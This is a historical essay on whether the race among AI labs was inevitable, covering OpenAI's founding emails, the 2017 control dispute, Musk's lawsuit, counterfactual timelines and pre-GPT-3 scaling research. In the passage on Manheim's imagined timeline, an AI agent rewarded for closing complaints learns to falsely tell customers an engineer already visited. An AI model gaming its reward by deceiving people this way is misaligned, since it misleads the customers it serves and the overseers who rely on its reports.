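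Sutskever could realistically have stayed at Google, which was offering him a great deal of money to do so, and he decided to leave at about the last possible moment. OpenAI would probably have opened without him, since the others had already agreed to join. It is less clear that it would have mattered without him, because Musk credited him with much of its later success.

The same emails contain some of the best evidence that OpenAI was racing Google. In February 2016 Musk told his colleagues to "imbue the company with a high sense of urgency" and said it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. A few days later he wrote to Brockman that they would either get the best people or "get whipped by Deepmind". In December 2016 he complained to colleagues at his brain-implant company, Neuralink, that OpenAI's nonprofit form might have been a mistake because it reduced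 the staff's sense of urgency. No customer or investor was pushing Musk to hurry. He wanted OpenAI to move faster because he expected DeepMind to get there first.

Others at OpenAI wanted limits. Altman's plans gave a safety board a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that they were not willing to destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race", because it would not matter who won if everyone died. So not everyone felt the same urgency, and a lab with the same staff but a less anxious main donor might have behaved differently.

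### The fight over control in 2017 and 2018

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they needed far more compute. Sutskever explained in a June email that labs had learned to combine hundreds of processors in one large experiment, so the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. He wanted to go from 600 processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and he thought the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. Donations were unlikely to cover that. On 21 July Brockman sketched a path for OpenAI from a nonprofit to a company in 2018 and finally, at a date he left open, to a government project.

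They then spent about six weeks negotiating over the company. A draft share table gave Musk 51.20 per cent and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01 per cent each, with the rest for employees. Musk wanted to be chief executive and appoint four directors. He expected the board to grow to perhaps sixteen people, which would have cut his share of the votes to a quarter, but he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control". Brockman and Sutskever wanted a firm guarantee that no single person would control AGI after two or three years.

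Sutskever and Brockman nearly gave in. Musk's wealth manager registered the new company on 15 September, and on 20 September the two sent Musk and Altman their warning about an "AGI dictatorship". They wrote that they had been considering their final commitment the day before, but had then realised they were making a mistake. Musk replied nine minutes later: "Discussions are over."

OpenAI later wrote that it "came close to accepting Elon's terms", and the email from the time supports this, but two people changed their minds overnight. This is the best documented of the alternatives that nearly happened in this history.

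It is less clear that Musk's victory would have calmed the field. He would have had no reason to found xAI, and OpenAI might never have turned to Microsoft, whose terms for a 2016 computing deal had made him feel "nauseous". But he had spent the previous year worrying that OpenAI was too slow. He might also have lost Brockman and Sutskever, whom he needed, and they could have started a second lab within months. When his chief of staff, Shivon Zilis, reported their doubts in August, Musk told her to encourage them "to go start a company".

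Another outcome under discussion was for OpenAI to stay a nonprofit, which Altman said he still wanted. Zilis's notes record that Holden Karnofsky, a prominent funder of work on AI risk, disliked the move to a for-profit company and had perhaps offered more money if OpenAI stayed as it was. OpenAI remained a nonprofit for another year and a half. It might have done so for longer, but it would have had much less money. Brockman reported in January 2018 that people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. If the founders had refused investors on principle, OpenAI would have struggled to keep up with Google as models became more expensive. Staying a nonprofit could therefore more plausibly have left fewer frontier labs than a different result in the fight over who would be chief executive.

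The other possibility was a merger with Tesla. Musk offered a budget that would start at a billion dollars and rise steeply. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla, so a merger could have given him the name without the researchers. He left in February 2018. In its 2024 account of the dispute, OpenAI says he told its leaders that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself, which would have added a second rival to Google alongside OpenAI.

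### DeepMind stays and Anthropic leaves

While OpenAI's founders fought over who would own their lab, DeepMind's founders were trying to regain control of theirs, or at least gain more independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, like those used by nonprofit groups, because they did not think a single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. According to *Book review*, Mallaby describes considerable tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who sounded short-sighted about what AI could become.

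The long negotiations show that both sides took the idea of an independent DeepMind seriously, but its founders had little to bargain with because they had sold the company and still needed Google's processors. Independence would not have removed any other lab. By 2021 OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 and taken Microsoft's money. But independence might have changed how DeepMind responded later and made the field calmer, because Google could not have ordered it to hurry a product out.

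When Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left with Daniela Amodei and five colleagues to found Anthropic, they took with them much of the experience of building GPT-3. Two organisations now had people who knew how to do it. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei denied that they had left over the Microsoft deal. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

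The seven people who left could have chosen to stay, or Altman could have offered them enough influence to keep them. Both are plausible, since people often stay in jobs where they disagree with the boss. But Amodei's explanation for leaving was general. If he thought it was futile to argue inside someone else's company, a concession on one question would probably only have delayed his departure. He gave that account in hindsight, as a successful founder, so it is much weaker evidence than the emails exchanged over nine minutes in September 2017.

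### The trial as evidence of motive

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. He had given $38 million to OpenAI as a nonprofit, and it later became a company worth hundreds of billions. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk knew this.

After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury took about two hours to reject Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI because he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory verdict and dismissed the claims on 18 May, AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Musk had three years to sue, and he sued in 2024. The jury found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury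 unanimously agrees* (2026). The jurors did not rule on the merits, Goldman notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, PBS reported.

The court therefore did not rule on why the founders acted as they did. A ruling on the merits would not have settled that either, because people can have good or selfish reasons for keeping or breaking a promise to a charity. Historians can use the trial's exhibits and compare them with the founders' sworn testimony.

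Musk's testimony looks worse in that comparison. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he argued that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it, but acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. In November 2015, before OpenAI opened, he told Altman that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better, and two years later he wanted most of OpenAI's shares.

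Altman testified that OpenAI's founders started it partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". The 2017 emails partly support him, since he resisted Musk's terms while Brockman and Sutskever wavered. But those two colleagues also told Altman that they did not understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was really his main motive.

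Private messages from 2015 to 2018 show that one motive was fear. They were written long before a lawsuit gave anyone a reason to misstate their motives. Musk feared Hassabis and Google, while Sutskever and Brockman feared Hassabis and then Musk. This supports the argument for contingency, because fear of a particular person depends on that person and on how well people know one another. The support is weaker than it first appears, because Musk became more afraid after meeting Hassabis, investing in his company and sitting on its safety board.

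### How far the critics go

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, put the argument most bluntly in 2023. He wrote that people working on AI safety in the early 2010s had wanted above all to avoid a race, and that the plan was to let DeepMind go slowly and get things right. In his view, Musk wrecked that plan by founding OpenAI, and the people who stayed after Musk left kept challenging everyone else to race. Alexander was assigning blame as much as explaining causes. His complaint would stand even if another rival would have appeared in 2018 without OpenAI, because someone can wreck a plan that would have failed anyway.

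Mallaby knows the quarrels better than most and still leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. *Book review* is "not convinced", partly because so much of his evidence concerns Musk's and Altman's behaviour. It objects in particular to a line in the book, which may express Hassabis's opinion rather than Mallaby's, that competition with China made it almost impossible to restrain competition among American labs. The reviewer suspects that the founders wanted the contest for less noble reasons and used China as an excuse.

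The emails mostly support the reviewer. In 2015 Altman and Musk wrote about Google. China comes up in July 2017, when Musk forwarded a news article about Beijing's plans for AI and called it "Maybe another reason to change course". By then OpenAI was a year and a half old, and its leaders were already discussing a for-profit company. Fear of China was not why OpenAI was founded, though it may have helped to keep the race going later.

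According to VandeHei, Kevin Roose's *The AGI Chronicles* portrays Hassabis as reluctant to race. That portrayal fits Alexander's story and Mallaby's equally well, because a reluctant person could be drawn into a race by particular rivals or by any rivals who happened to appear.

### One founding after another

The main reply to this argument is that people kept founding labs. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI because they feared Google, the Amodeis founded Anthropic to follow their own vision, and Musk founded xAI in 2023 after losing control of OpenAI. A single founding might have been an accident, but these were several, by different people with different reasons, so it seems that if any one had been stopped, another would have come along.

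Those who hold the founders responsible can reasonably answer that most of the people who founded the later labs had worked in the earlier ones.

| Lab | Founded | Connection to an earlier lab |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Musk had invested in DeepMind; Sutskever came from Google |
| Anthropic | 2021 | All seven founders came from OpenAI |
| Inflection | 2022 | Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind |
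| xAI | 2023 | Musk had co-founded OpenAI |
| Mistral | 2023 | Its founders came from DeepMind and Meta (formerly Facebook) |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | None; it grew out of a Chinese hedge fund |

If the later labs grew out of the earlier ones, they are not independent evidence that a race was coming. Suppose, as an invented example, that Google had four possible rivals, each with an even chance of appearing: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and one lab with no connection to the other three. If the four chances are independent, preventing OpenAI leaves three possible rivals, and the chance that none appears is 12.5 per cent. But if Anthropic and xAI could only have come out of OpenAI, preventing OpenAI removes all three, and the chance that Google faces no rival rises to 50 per cent.

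| If OpenAI never starts | Rivals still possible | Chance that none appears |
|---|---|---|
| The labs arise independently | 3 | 12.5% |
| Anthropic and xAI need OpenAI first | 1 | 50% |

The truth lies between these rows, because a list of previous employers does not show what people would have done if those employers had never existed. OpenAI gave Anthropic's founders practice in training large language models, colleagues they trusted and leaders they wanted to get away from. Without OpenAI, Dario Amodei might have stayed at Google Brain, his former employer, and found similar colleagues and different leaders to disagree with. Musk's case is stronger evidence that OpenAI gave its rivals a motive than that it gave them skills. He already knew how to raise money, but he might have had little reason to start an AI company in 2023 if he had not lost an earlier one.

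Google also lost researchers who started language-model companies without passing through OpenAI. Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the transformer paper, co-founded Cohere in 2019. Noam Shazeer, who also co-wrote it, left with Daniel De Freitas in 2021 and founded Character.AI after Google declined to release the chatbot they had built. Google's caution was therefore a reason for some of its best researchers to leave. But neither company became a frontier lab on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic, so these examples don't show that Google would have faced an equal rival.

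## The argument that other founders would have brought a later and different race

Cohere and Character.AI suggest that Google would have had competitors even without OpenAI, but perhaps weaker ones with less interest in AGI. Some people therefore blame the race partly on the market and partly on the founders. They think competition between AI companies was likely, but that when it began, who took part and how they treated risk depended on who started first.

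David Manheim (2025) makes this argument through an imagined history in *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*. He was answering people who blame Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligent AI, for getting founders and funders interested in AGI. Manheim accepts that the resulting labs sped up progress but thinks the critics forget what else those labs did.

### Manheim's quiet timeline

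Manheim supposes that Yudkowsky never talked to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, that the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never worried about AI, and that nobody took AGI seriously outside science fiction. In this scenario, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist, so Google Brain, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs lead the field.

According to this argument, AlexNet would still have appeared with other founders, but companies would have bought processors and refitted data centres years later than they did. Researchers would still have invented the transformer while working on machine translation, but nobody would have been talking about general intelligence or making models ever larger.

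In 2021 cloud companies begin to sell language models between GPT-2 and GPT-3 in ability. They see little reason to pay for training on people's preferences, so the models are useful but erratic. Customers buy them anyway because they save money, for instance by negotiating prices with suppliers. Hobbyists then train much larger models on stolen data and get much better results, but cannot afford to continue. Over the next couple of years the big companies quietly take the idea.

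The industry reaches the training compute of GPT-3.5 in 2025 and the size of GPT-4 in 2026, about three years after OpenAI did. It then catches up, with chips better and cheaper by then and companies spending billions of dollars on models that they start using internally in 2027.

Accidents begin in 2025. A telecom company rewards an AI agent for closing complaints quickly, and the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found nothing wrong. A hospital chain's agents write discharge plans in jargon that nurses copy without fully understanding, and patients die. Managers treat each accident as an ordinary fault, and the hospital chain, for example, introduces a compulsory template. People do not start to ask until 2027 what would happen if the systems became more generally capable, and safety does not look urgent until 2028, when it is probably too late.

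Manheim concludes that a world without safety-minded labs would not have had a slower timeline overall, let alone more time to solve safety problems. Someone would still have discovered the benefits of larger models, and he expects that "later discovery means progress accelerates faster, with far less attention paid to safety". In his scenario, the race therefore starts later but does not finish much later. He offers this as a warning to people who assume that somebody would always have worried about safety, and says that none of it is evidence.

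For most of the story, the companies don't race to build AGI, because nobody is thinking about it or expects a rival to build it. They compete for customers and are still careless. If Manheim is right, preventing the race would not by itself have made AI development safer.

### Which steps he argues for

| Step in the timeline | Support |
|---|---|
| Companies invest in AI more slowly | Argued: few people with money expect AGI |
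| They sell models with little safety training | Argued: it is expensive, and they leave safety to their customers |
| Hobbyists are the first to try much larger models | Narrated |
| The Dutch company ASML loses its monopoly on advanced chipmaking machines | Mostly narrated |
| Companies catch up quickly once they start scaling | Partly argued: they use newer and cheaper hardware |
| Nobody sees a wider danger until 2027 | Partly argued: each accident looks like an ordinary fault |

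Manheim's what-if breaks the rule of changing as little as possible, because it supposes that nobody took AGI seriously. That is much harder to imagine than Yudkowsky missing three conversations. One commenter on the essay pointed out that philosophy students already learned about thinking machines, the chess computer Deep Blue had been a major cultural event, and writers such as Ray Kurzweil were predicting when computers would match people. The commenter guessed that without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, AI in 2025 would have been six months to a year behind, with different companies in front and less attention to catastrophe. Others would have introduced founders to funders, perhaps a little later or less well. This guess supports the direction of Manheim's argument, but its delay is a third of his or less.

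Another problem is that the story makes chips easier to get when companies need them to catch up. Pandemic shortages and pressure from European regulators lead ASML to license its technology to Intel, Nvidia and others. Manheim says only that people had paid little attention to protecting ASML's monopoly, but a lack of worry about AGI would not have led regulators to break it up. Like Fogel's early motor car, this is a second change that helps the first one produce the desired result. If ASML had kept its monopoly, companies might have caught up more slowly, and the world might have gained some of the extra time that it doesn't get in Manheim's story. He also has training data grow from trillions to quintillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) within months. That millionfold increase would bring the total to more than 100 million tokens for every person alive, so the speed of the catch-up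 in the story can't serve as an estimate.

The slow start is more convincing. Manheim, replying to comments, asked whether Microsoft and Facebook would really have focused on language models, given their goals. He compared the technology to solar power, which he said companies largely abandoned for a couple of decades without excitement or market pressure. The comparison is imperfect because solar power was expensive, while the models in his story save customers money from the beginning.

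Another commenter suggested that Replika, which sells AI companions, would have discovered large language models on its own. Manheim answered that Replika's early chatbots did not scale well and that the company soon replaced them with a model based on GPT-2. So a company that had paying customers and good reason to want a better chatbot still relied on OpenAI's work. This supports the argument that the race would have come later under other founders, but it doesn't show how much later. That depends on how close other researchers were to the same discovery.

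### What frightened founders changed

Manheim's companies overlook the danger partly because nobody who runs them has ever worried about it. Several real founders had worried about it for years, and people argued in 2023 about how much difference this made. In *Lying is Cowardice not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabe accused people in AI safety of publicly supporting mild measures while privately believing that all progress towards AGI should stop. A commenter replied that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had made Leahy and Gabe's campaigning far easier, because the public takes a warning more seriously when it comes from the head of a leading AI company. The commenter thought that without those labs, Google Brain, Meta and Nvidia would have led the field, and their leaders would have dismissed the risk as "sci-fi nonsense".

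Campaigners who thought the labs were reckless quoted people who had built them, which supports this point. Control AI, a group whose director also worked at Leahy's company, Conjecture, sent a truck with a video screen around Parliament Square in London. The video showed Altman describing the bad outcome of AGI as "lights out for all of us" and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, putting the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent.

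Another commenter in the same argument thought that famous AI scientists already knew the arguments about risk, but took them seriously only when they were impressed by what the models could do. On this view, OpenAI mattered because it showed them GPT early, but an equally capable model from another company would have alarmed them just as much. The public would have believed the scientists even if that company disagreed.

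This is plausible for scientists outside the labs, but it cannot explain precautions that came before the capabilities. DeepMind's founders obtained their safety board in 2014, and Altman proposed a "second key" for dangerous releases before OpenAI had trained a GPT model. Fear also depends on what people already expect. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, remembers walking around the OpenAI office with Dario Amodei while the company was building GPT-1 and GPT-2 with more and more compute. They felt they were seeing around a corner "others didn't know was there", and they were "a little frightened". Their fear did follow results, as the objection predicts, but the results came from models that were weak by later standards.

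It would probably have taken stronger models to frighten people who did not expect AGI. In Manheim's timeline, such models exist by 2026, when companies train systems the size of GPT-4. If those systems alarmed scientists, the alarm would come a year or two earlier than he supposes. In reply to a similar objection, Manheim said that some intelligent people still dismiss the danger after hearing the arguments for years. That shows the arguments don't persuade everyone, but it takes far fewer people to raise an alarm.

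Fear of AI made founders careful, but it also led some to move faster. Musk was as frightened as anyone at OpenAI, and his emails show that he used the fear as a reason to hurry. The same founders may therefore have brought forward both the warnings and the technology itself. Judging whether this left the world safer requires knowing how much the warnings achieved. The published safety policies are the easiest of their effects to examine.

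Under a responsible scaling policy, a lab commits to adding safeguards or pausing when its models develop certain dangerous abilities. Critics doubt that such policies restrain anyone. In the discussion under *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, a series of brief posts by an AI safety researcher, one commenter had assumed that the policies were public relations, and expected a lab to rewrite the policy or the tests if the policy ever got in the way of a release. Another commenter answered that Anthropic's employees do not see their policy that way, and that Amodei probably doesn't either. Both could be right, since people can sincerely adopt a rule and still change it when it becomes burdensome. Founders' beliefs therefore help explain why a lab would write such a policy, but are a weaker guide to whether it would follow the policy.

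### How much of the race depended on its path

In 2025 two people tried to estimate how much of the race was due to its particular history. They were commenting on Greenblatt's post *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, about how to stop ordinary people from losing power once AI can do their jobs. One of them, Rudolf Laine, who wrote *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) with Luke Drago, thought the race towards agentic AGI (AGI that carries out long tasks by itself) was much closer to "50% cultural/path-dependent" than to 5 per cent.

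Laine's reason was that particular beliefs about AGI and how soon it will arrive strongly influence the major labs. He thought these beliefs were probably broadly true, but doubted that the industry would have adopted them so early in other histories. He also thought individuals greatly affect how people use machines. For example, he said computers would be much harder to use if Steve Jobs had never lived.

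The other commenter considered the race much less path-dependent, because companies had enormously increased the compute they used, training on raw data alone had begun to give smaller gains, and research in general depends less on its path than people think. The commenter also cited the "bitter lesson", a claim by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* explains that Sutton found that methods that improve with more computation keep beating methods that rely on human expertise. For example, chess programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat programs built around chess knowledge.

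The commenter's last reason was that replacing a worker is worth far more money than helping one, because a system that handles 90 per cent of cases still needs a person to watch for the rest. One start-up that set out to automate mortgage approvals could handle the easy 90 per cent but still needed people most of the time. If this is generally true, companies would have aimed at full automation whatever their founders believed about AGI.

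The growth of compute is weak evidence about the years before it happened, since founders who believed in scaling helped to cause it. Particular events and choices may have shaped the race heavily in 2015 and very little by 2025. Sutton's bitter lesson is better evidence because it would hold however history had gone. But Sutton also warned that researchers resist the lesson because they find it satisfying to build their own knowledge into a system. Researchers who resist it would learn it late, as Manheim's timeline supposes.

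The two commenters also disagreed about whether companies had any good alternative to replacing workers. *Are Technologies Inevitable* gives a general reason to doubt that they did. Even if an enormous number of technologies are possible, only a few may be useful, and inventors can look ahead for those far better than evolution can. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, similarly claims that people discover technologies rather than create them. The Cosmos Institute replies that people invent technology and can steer it, and that AI designed to work with people might compete with full automation, as renewable energy competes with other fuels. A commercially successful example would support the Institute's case better than this analogy does.

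Neither commenter explained what the percentages measure. If inevitability means robustness, 50 per cent could mean that labs would be racing towards agentic AGI by 2025 in half of the plausible alternative histories. Laine's opponent could accept that figure and still expect the same race to start by 2035 in nearly all the others.

### What would count against this position

Manheim agrees with the structural argument that large companies would have found the technology eventually, and with the founders' critics that a few people made it arrive sooner. But he rejects the idea behind much of their criticism, that the world would have been safer without the founders.

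The claim that the race would have come later would be weaker if it turned out that a company with no interest in AGI was about to train something like GPT-3 around 2020. The claim about attitudes to risk could be tested by comparing labs with different kinds of founders, at similar levels of capability and before any law required precautions. If commercial companies took the same precautions without copying anyone, founders' beliefs would matter less. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, and in May 2024 sixteen companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. That promise is weak evidence against the importance of founders, because the commercial companies had Anthropic's example to follow and governments were asking them to sign.

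Musk's own lab, xAI, is harder to reconcile with the position. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the safety report that its main rivals usually publish at launch, yet it should be among the most careful labs if a founder's fear of AI reliably makes a lab careful.

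## Would others soon have built large language models anyway?

If another company was about to train something like GPT-3 in 2020, history would have been much the same without OpenAI. Large language models would have arrived a year or two later, and another lab would have shown investors that they worked. If nobody else was close, the decisions of a few founders may have brought the race forward by many years.

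To build GPT-3, researchers first had to discover that a network trained only to predict text becomes useful for many other tasks, and that such networks improve predictably as they grow. Then somebody had to risk millions of dollars on a model ten times larger than any comparable one. Other labs could have been close to making these discoveries without being close to taking that risk.

### Who had what, and when

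Andrews writes in *What the AI Insiders Knew (and When They Knew It)* that eight Google researchers published the transformer on 12 June 2017. Most of the later sizes in the table come from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), and DeepMind's paper on its Gopher model, *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021).

| Published | Organisation | Work | Parameters |
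|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Google | Transformer | – |
| December 2017 | Baidu (China) | Study of how error falls with more data | – |
| June 2018 | OpenAI | GPT-1 | 0.1 billion |
| October 2018 | Google | BERT | 0.3 billion |
| February 2019 | OpenAI | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion |
| September 2019 | Nvidia | Megatron | 8.3 billion |
| October 2019 | Google | T5 | 11 billion |
| January 2020 | OpenAI | Scaling laws | Up to 1.5 billion |
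| January 2020 | Google | Meena, a chatbot | 2.6 billion |
| February 2020 | Microsoft | Turing-NLG | 17 billion |
| April 2020 | Facebook | BlenderBot, a chatbot | 9.4 billion |
| **May 2020** | **OpenAI** | **GPT-3** | **175 billion** |
| April 2021 | Huawei (China) | PanGu-α | 200 billion |
| May 2021 | Naver (South Korea) | HyperCLOVA | 204 billion |
| August 2021 | AI21 Labs (Israel) | Jurassic-1 | 178 billion |
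| October 2021 | Microsoft and Nvidia | Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion |
| December 2021 | DeepMind | Gopher, trained in late 2020 | 280 billion |
| December 2021 | Baidu (China) | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 260 billion |
| January 2022 | Google | LaMDA, a chatbot | 137 billion |

Work that other labs published before May 2020 can be evidence that they were moving toward large language models on their own. Later work may be imitation, because by then anyone could read OpenAI's GPT-3 paper.

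### What other labs knew before GPT-3

Several groups found within ten months of one another that a network trained to predict text could then learn other language tasks from relatively little data. Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published a version of this method in January 2018, OpenAI presented GPT-1 in June, and Google presented BERT in October. Google's researchers knew about GPT-1 and made one version of BERT the same size to compare the two, but Howard and Ruder had published before OpenAI. BERT's success set off what *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) calls a "gold rush" of ever larger language models. That rush would probably have happened without OpenAI, perhaps a little later.

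More than one group also discovered that the improvement is predictable. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained Baidu's versions of the best models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on slices of a dataset. They started with about a thousandth of the data, roughly doubled the slice each time, and looked for the best model size for each slice. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time. In all four fields, error followed a power law in the amount of data. The exponents ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, so doubling the data cut the error by between 5 and 22 per cent. A better network design lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper.

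Baidu's researchers also wrote that collecting data and adding compute was a less risky way to improve a product than looking for better designs, which often depended on "unreliable epiphany". In September 2019, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* gave a way to predict error from the size of the model and the dataset together.

OpenAI followed in January 2020 with its own study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) named Baidu's study among the closest earlier work, but they added a formula for dividing compute between model size and training text. By their formula, a lab with a thousand times more compute should make its model about 155 times larger and train it on only six or seven times as much text. Baidu's researchers had found that data should grow faster than the model, so OpenAI's result was a much stronger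 argument for building very large models.

The two findings are less independent than they look. Dario Amodei, who guided OpenAI's study, had previously worked on speech recognition at Baidu, and Hestness and colleagues cite his Baidu paper as an earlier sign of a power law. This connection also means that the idea did not start at OpenAI.

Companies other than OpenAI were also building larger models. Between BERT in October 2018 and Turing-NLG in February 2020, their largest grew from about 0.3 billion to 17 billion parameters, doubling roughly every three months. At that pace, one of them would have reached GPT-3's size around the end of 2020. But that estimate relies on only two models, which makes it a poor forecast, and the early increases in size were cheap. Nvidia and Microsoft built their models partly to show off software for training large networks, which didn't require spending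 as much as OpenAI did on GPT-3.

Google may have been closest, although it was trying to make a better chatbot. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, found that versions of Google's chatbot Meena that predicted the next word better also gave replies that people judged more sensible and specific. The full version scored 79 per cent on a measure of these two qualities, against 86 per cent for people. Adiwardana and colleagues thought better prediction might be enough to close the gap, which is nearly the reasoning behind GPT-3.

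Meena was a small model, but training it took about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, roughly a third of what GPT-3 took, according to *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 series of reports for Rethink Priorities. Google used this compute to run the model over the same 40 billion words more than a hundred times. Under OpenAI's scaling laws, it would have been better used on a far larger model and fewer passes. So Google already had close to the compute it needed to train a large language model, and somebody there only had to decide to use it differently.

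Nobody built a language model as large as GPT-3 before OpenAI did, and the jump in size mattered because it showed how well a model could pick up a new task from a few examples. Earlier models usually needed further training on thousands of examples for each new task. Brown and colleagues put a few examples into the text that GPT-3 was reading and didn't change its parameters. On one trivia test, it answered 64.3 per cent of questions correctly with no examples and 71.2 per cent with several, which matched the best systems trained specially to answer from memory. Larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones, so a lab that had gradually reached 20 or 30 billion parameters would have seen a weaker effect and had less reason to continue.

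### What came after it

After GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, eleven months passed before another lab published a language model of similar kind and size. The models that followed from Huawei, Naver and AI21 Labs had between 178 and 204 billion parameters. Three unconnected teams are unlikely to have chosen sizes so close to GPT-3's by chance, so they were probably trying to match it.

Rae and colleagues at DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020, using 4,096 of Google's chips, and published it a year later. Rethink Priorities therefore counts only seven months from GPT-3's publication to a better model. Meta took 23 months to finish OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, and share its parameters with researchers.

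Even so, Gopher has strong links to OpenAI. It uses GPT-2's design with two changes, and it was trained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 and was the last author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived. He said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". DeepMind's start is evidence that a second lab was already scaling up language models before GPT-3 was public, but a former OpenAI researcher had helped start that work.

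OpenAI's staff apparently thought rivals might be close. One of them told the researcher Toby Shevlane that OpenAI had held back the GPT-3 paper for months, and that waiting was nerve-racking because another lab might publish first. Cottier guesses, without much confidence, that OpenAI had finished training the model by October 2019. If so, OpenAI was about 14 months ahead of DeepMind, and the fear was misplaced.

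### Why DeepMind did not go first

DeepMind had Google's processors, some of the field's best researchers and an explicit aim of building AGI, yet it did not build GPT-3. This is among the strongest evidence that a capable lab could miss the opportunity.

After ChatGPT came out, Hassabis gave Mallaby two reasons for having doubted language models. One was that he thought words alone could not teach a machine what the world is like. A system that had read all of Wikipedia might know a great deal, he reasoned, but it would not know what a glass weighs or that it smashes when dropped. DeepMind's business plan had listed the hypothesis "that language is intelligence expressed" among the field's mistakes. The lab therefore trained its systems to act in games and simulations.

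Hassabis also doubted that any collection of text could cover the vast range of possible human behaviour. He would have expected a model trained on the internet's roughly 14 trillion words to be "pathetic". He now thinks that human experience varies less than he had assumed, and that language contains more about the physical world, partly because the people who rate a model's answers have lived in that world.

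DeepMind's organisation also made the bet less attractive. *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an essay by a former DeepMind researcher, points out that GPT-3 did not solve anything the way DeepMind's programs had solved the board game Go or protein structure prediction. Nobody knew in advance how much training would be enough, or which test would show that it had worked. A lab that judged itself by papers in the best journals had little reason to spend heavily on a project that reviewers might dismiss as "just engineering". OpenAI employed more engineers without academic careers to protect, and in 2019 it had yet to prove itself.

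The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* in response to GPT-3, thought that money made DeepMind patient as well. DeepMind could rely on Google's income and work through the components of intelligence one at a time for another decade or two, while OpenAI had to bet on a single idea that larger labs did not believe.

Hassabis's doubts were his own, but most of the field shared the academic habits. Both would have lasted longer without OpenAI to prove them wrong. But both were much weaker among the Google engineers who were already building chatbots, and DeepMind's reluctance could not have stopped those engineers.

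### Scaling as a choice

The journalist Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* (2025) that building ever larger models was a choice among several technical directions. Researchers were also trying to make AI that needed less data and energy, and to combine neural networks with explicit rules. In her account, OpenAI's leaders chose scale because of what they believed about AGI and because it suited a company that wanted to lead. Once scaling worked, money and researchers moved to it, leaving the other approaches short of both.

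DeepMind's history supports her, because it had the same goal and more resources, looked at the same technology, and chose something else. Gwern went further in 2020 and predicted that scaling was so unpopular that few labs would change their research plans because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". But scaling did not stay unpopular once GPT-3 had shown that it worked, and at least five organisations outside OpenAI trained models of similar size by the end of 2021. These labs were willing to follow OpenAI but less willing to make another increase as large, since the largest of their models was only three times the size of GPT-3, whereas GPT-3 had been 117 times the size of GPT-2.

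A technical direction stays unexplored only if every lab declines to pursue it, which is a difficulty for Hao's argument. Suppose, as an invented example, that six large companies each have a 20 per cent chance per year of betting on a very large model. The chance that none of them does so in two years is about 7 per cent. If each has a 5 per cent chance per year, the figure is 54 per cent after two years and 21 per cent after five. The real chances would not be independent, since researchers at different companies read the same papers and shared the same doubts, so a long delay is more plausible than these figures suggest. But OpenAI could have had a real choice about scaling in 2019 even if the whole field would have found it hard to avoid for a decade.

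### The record of multiple discovery

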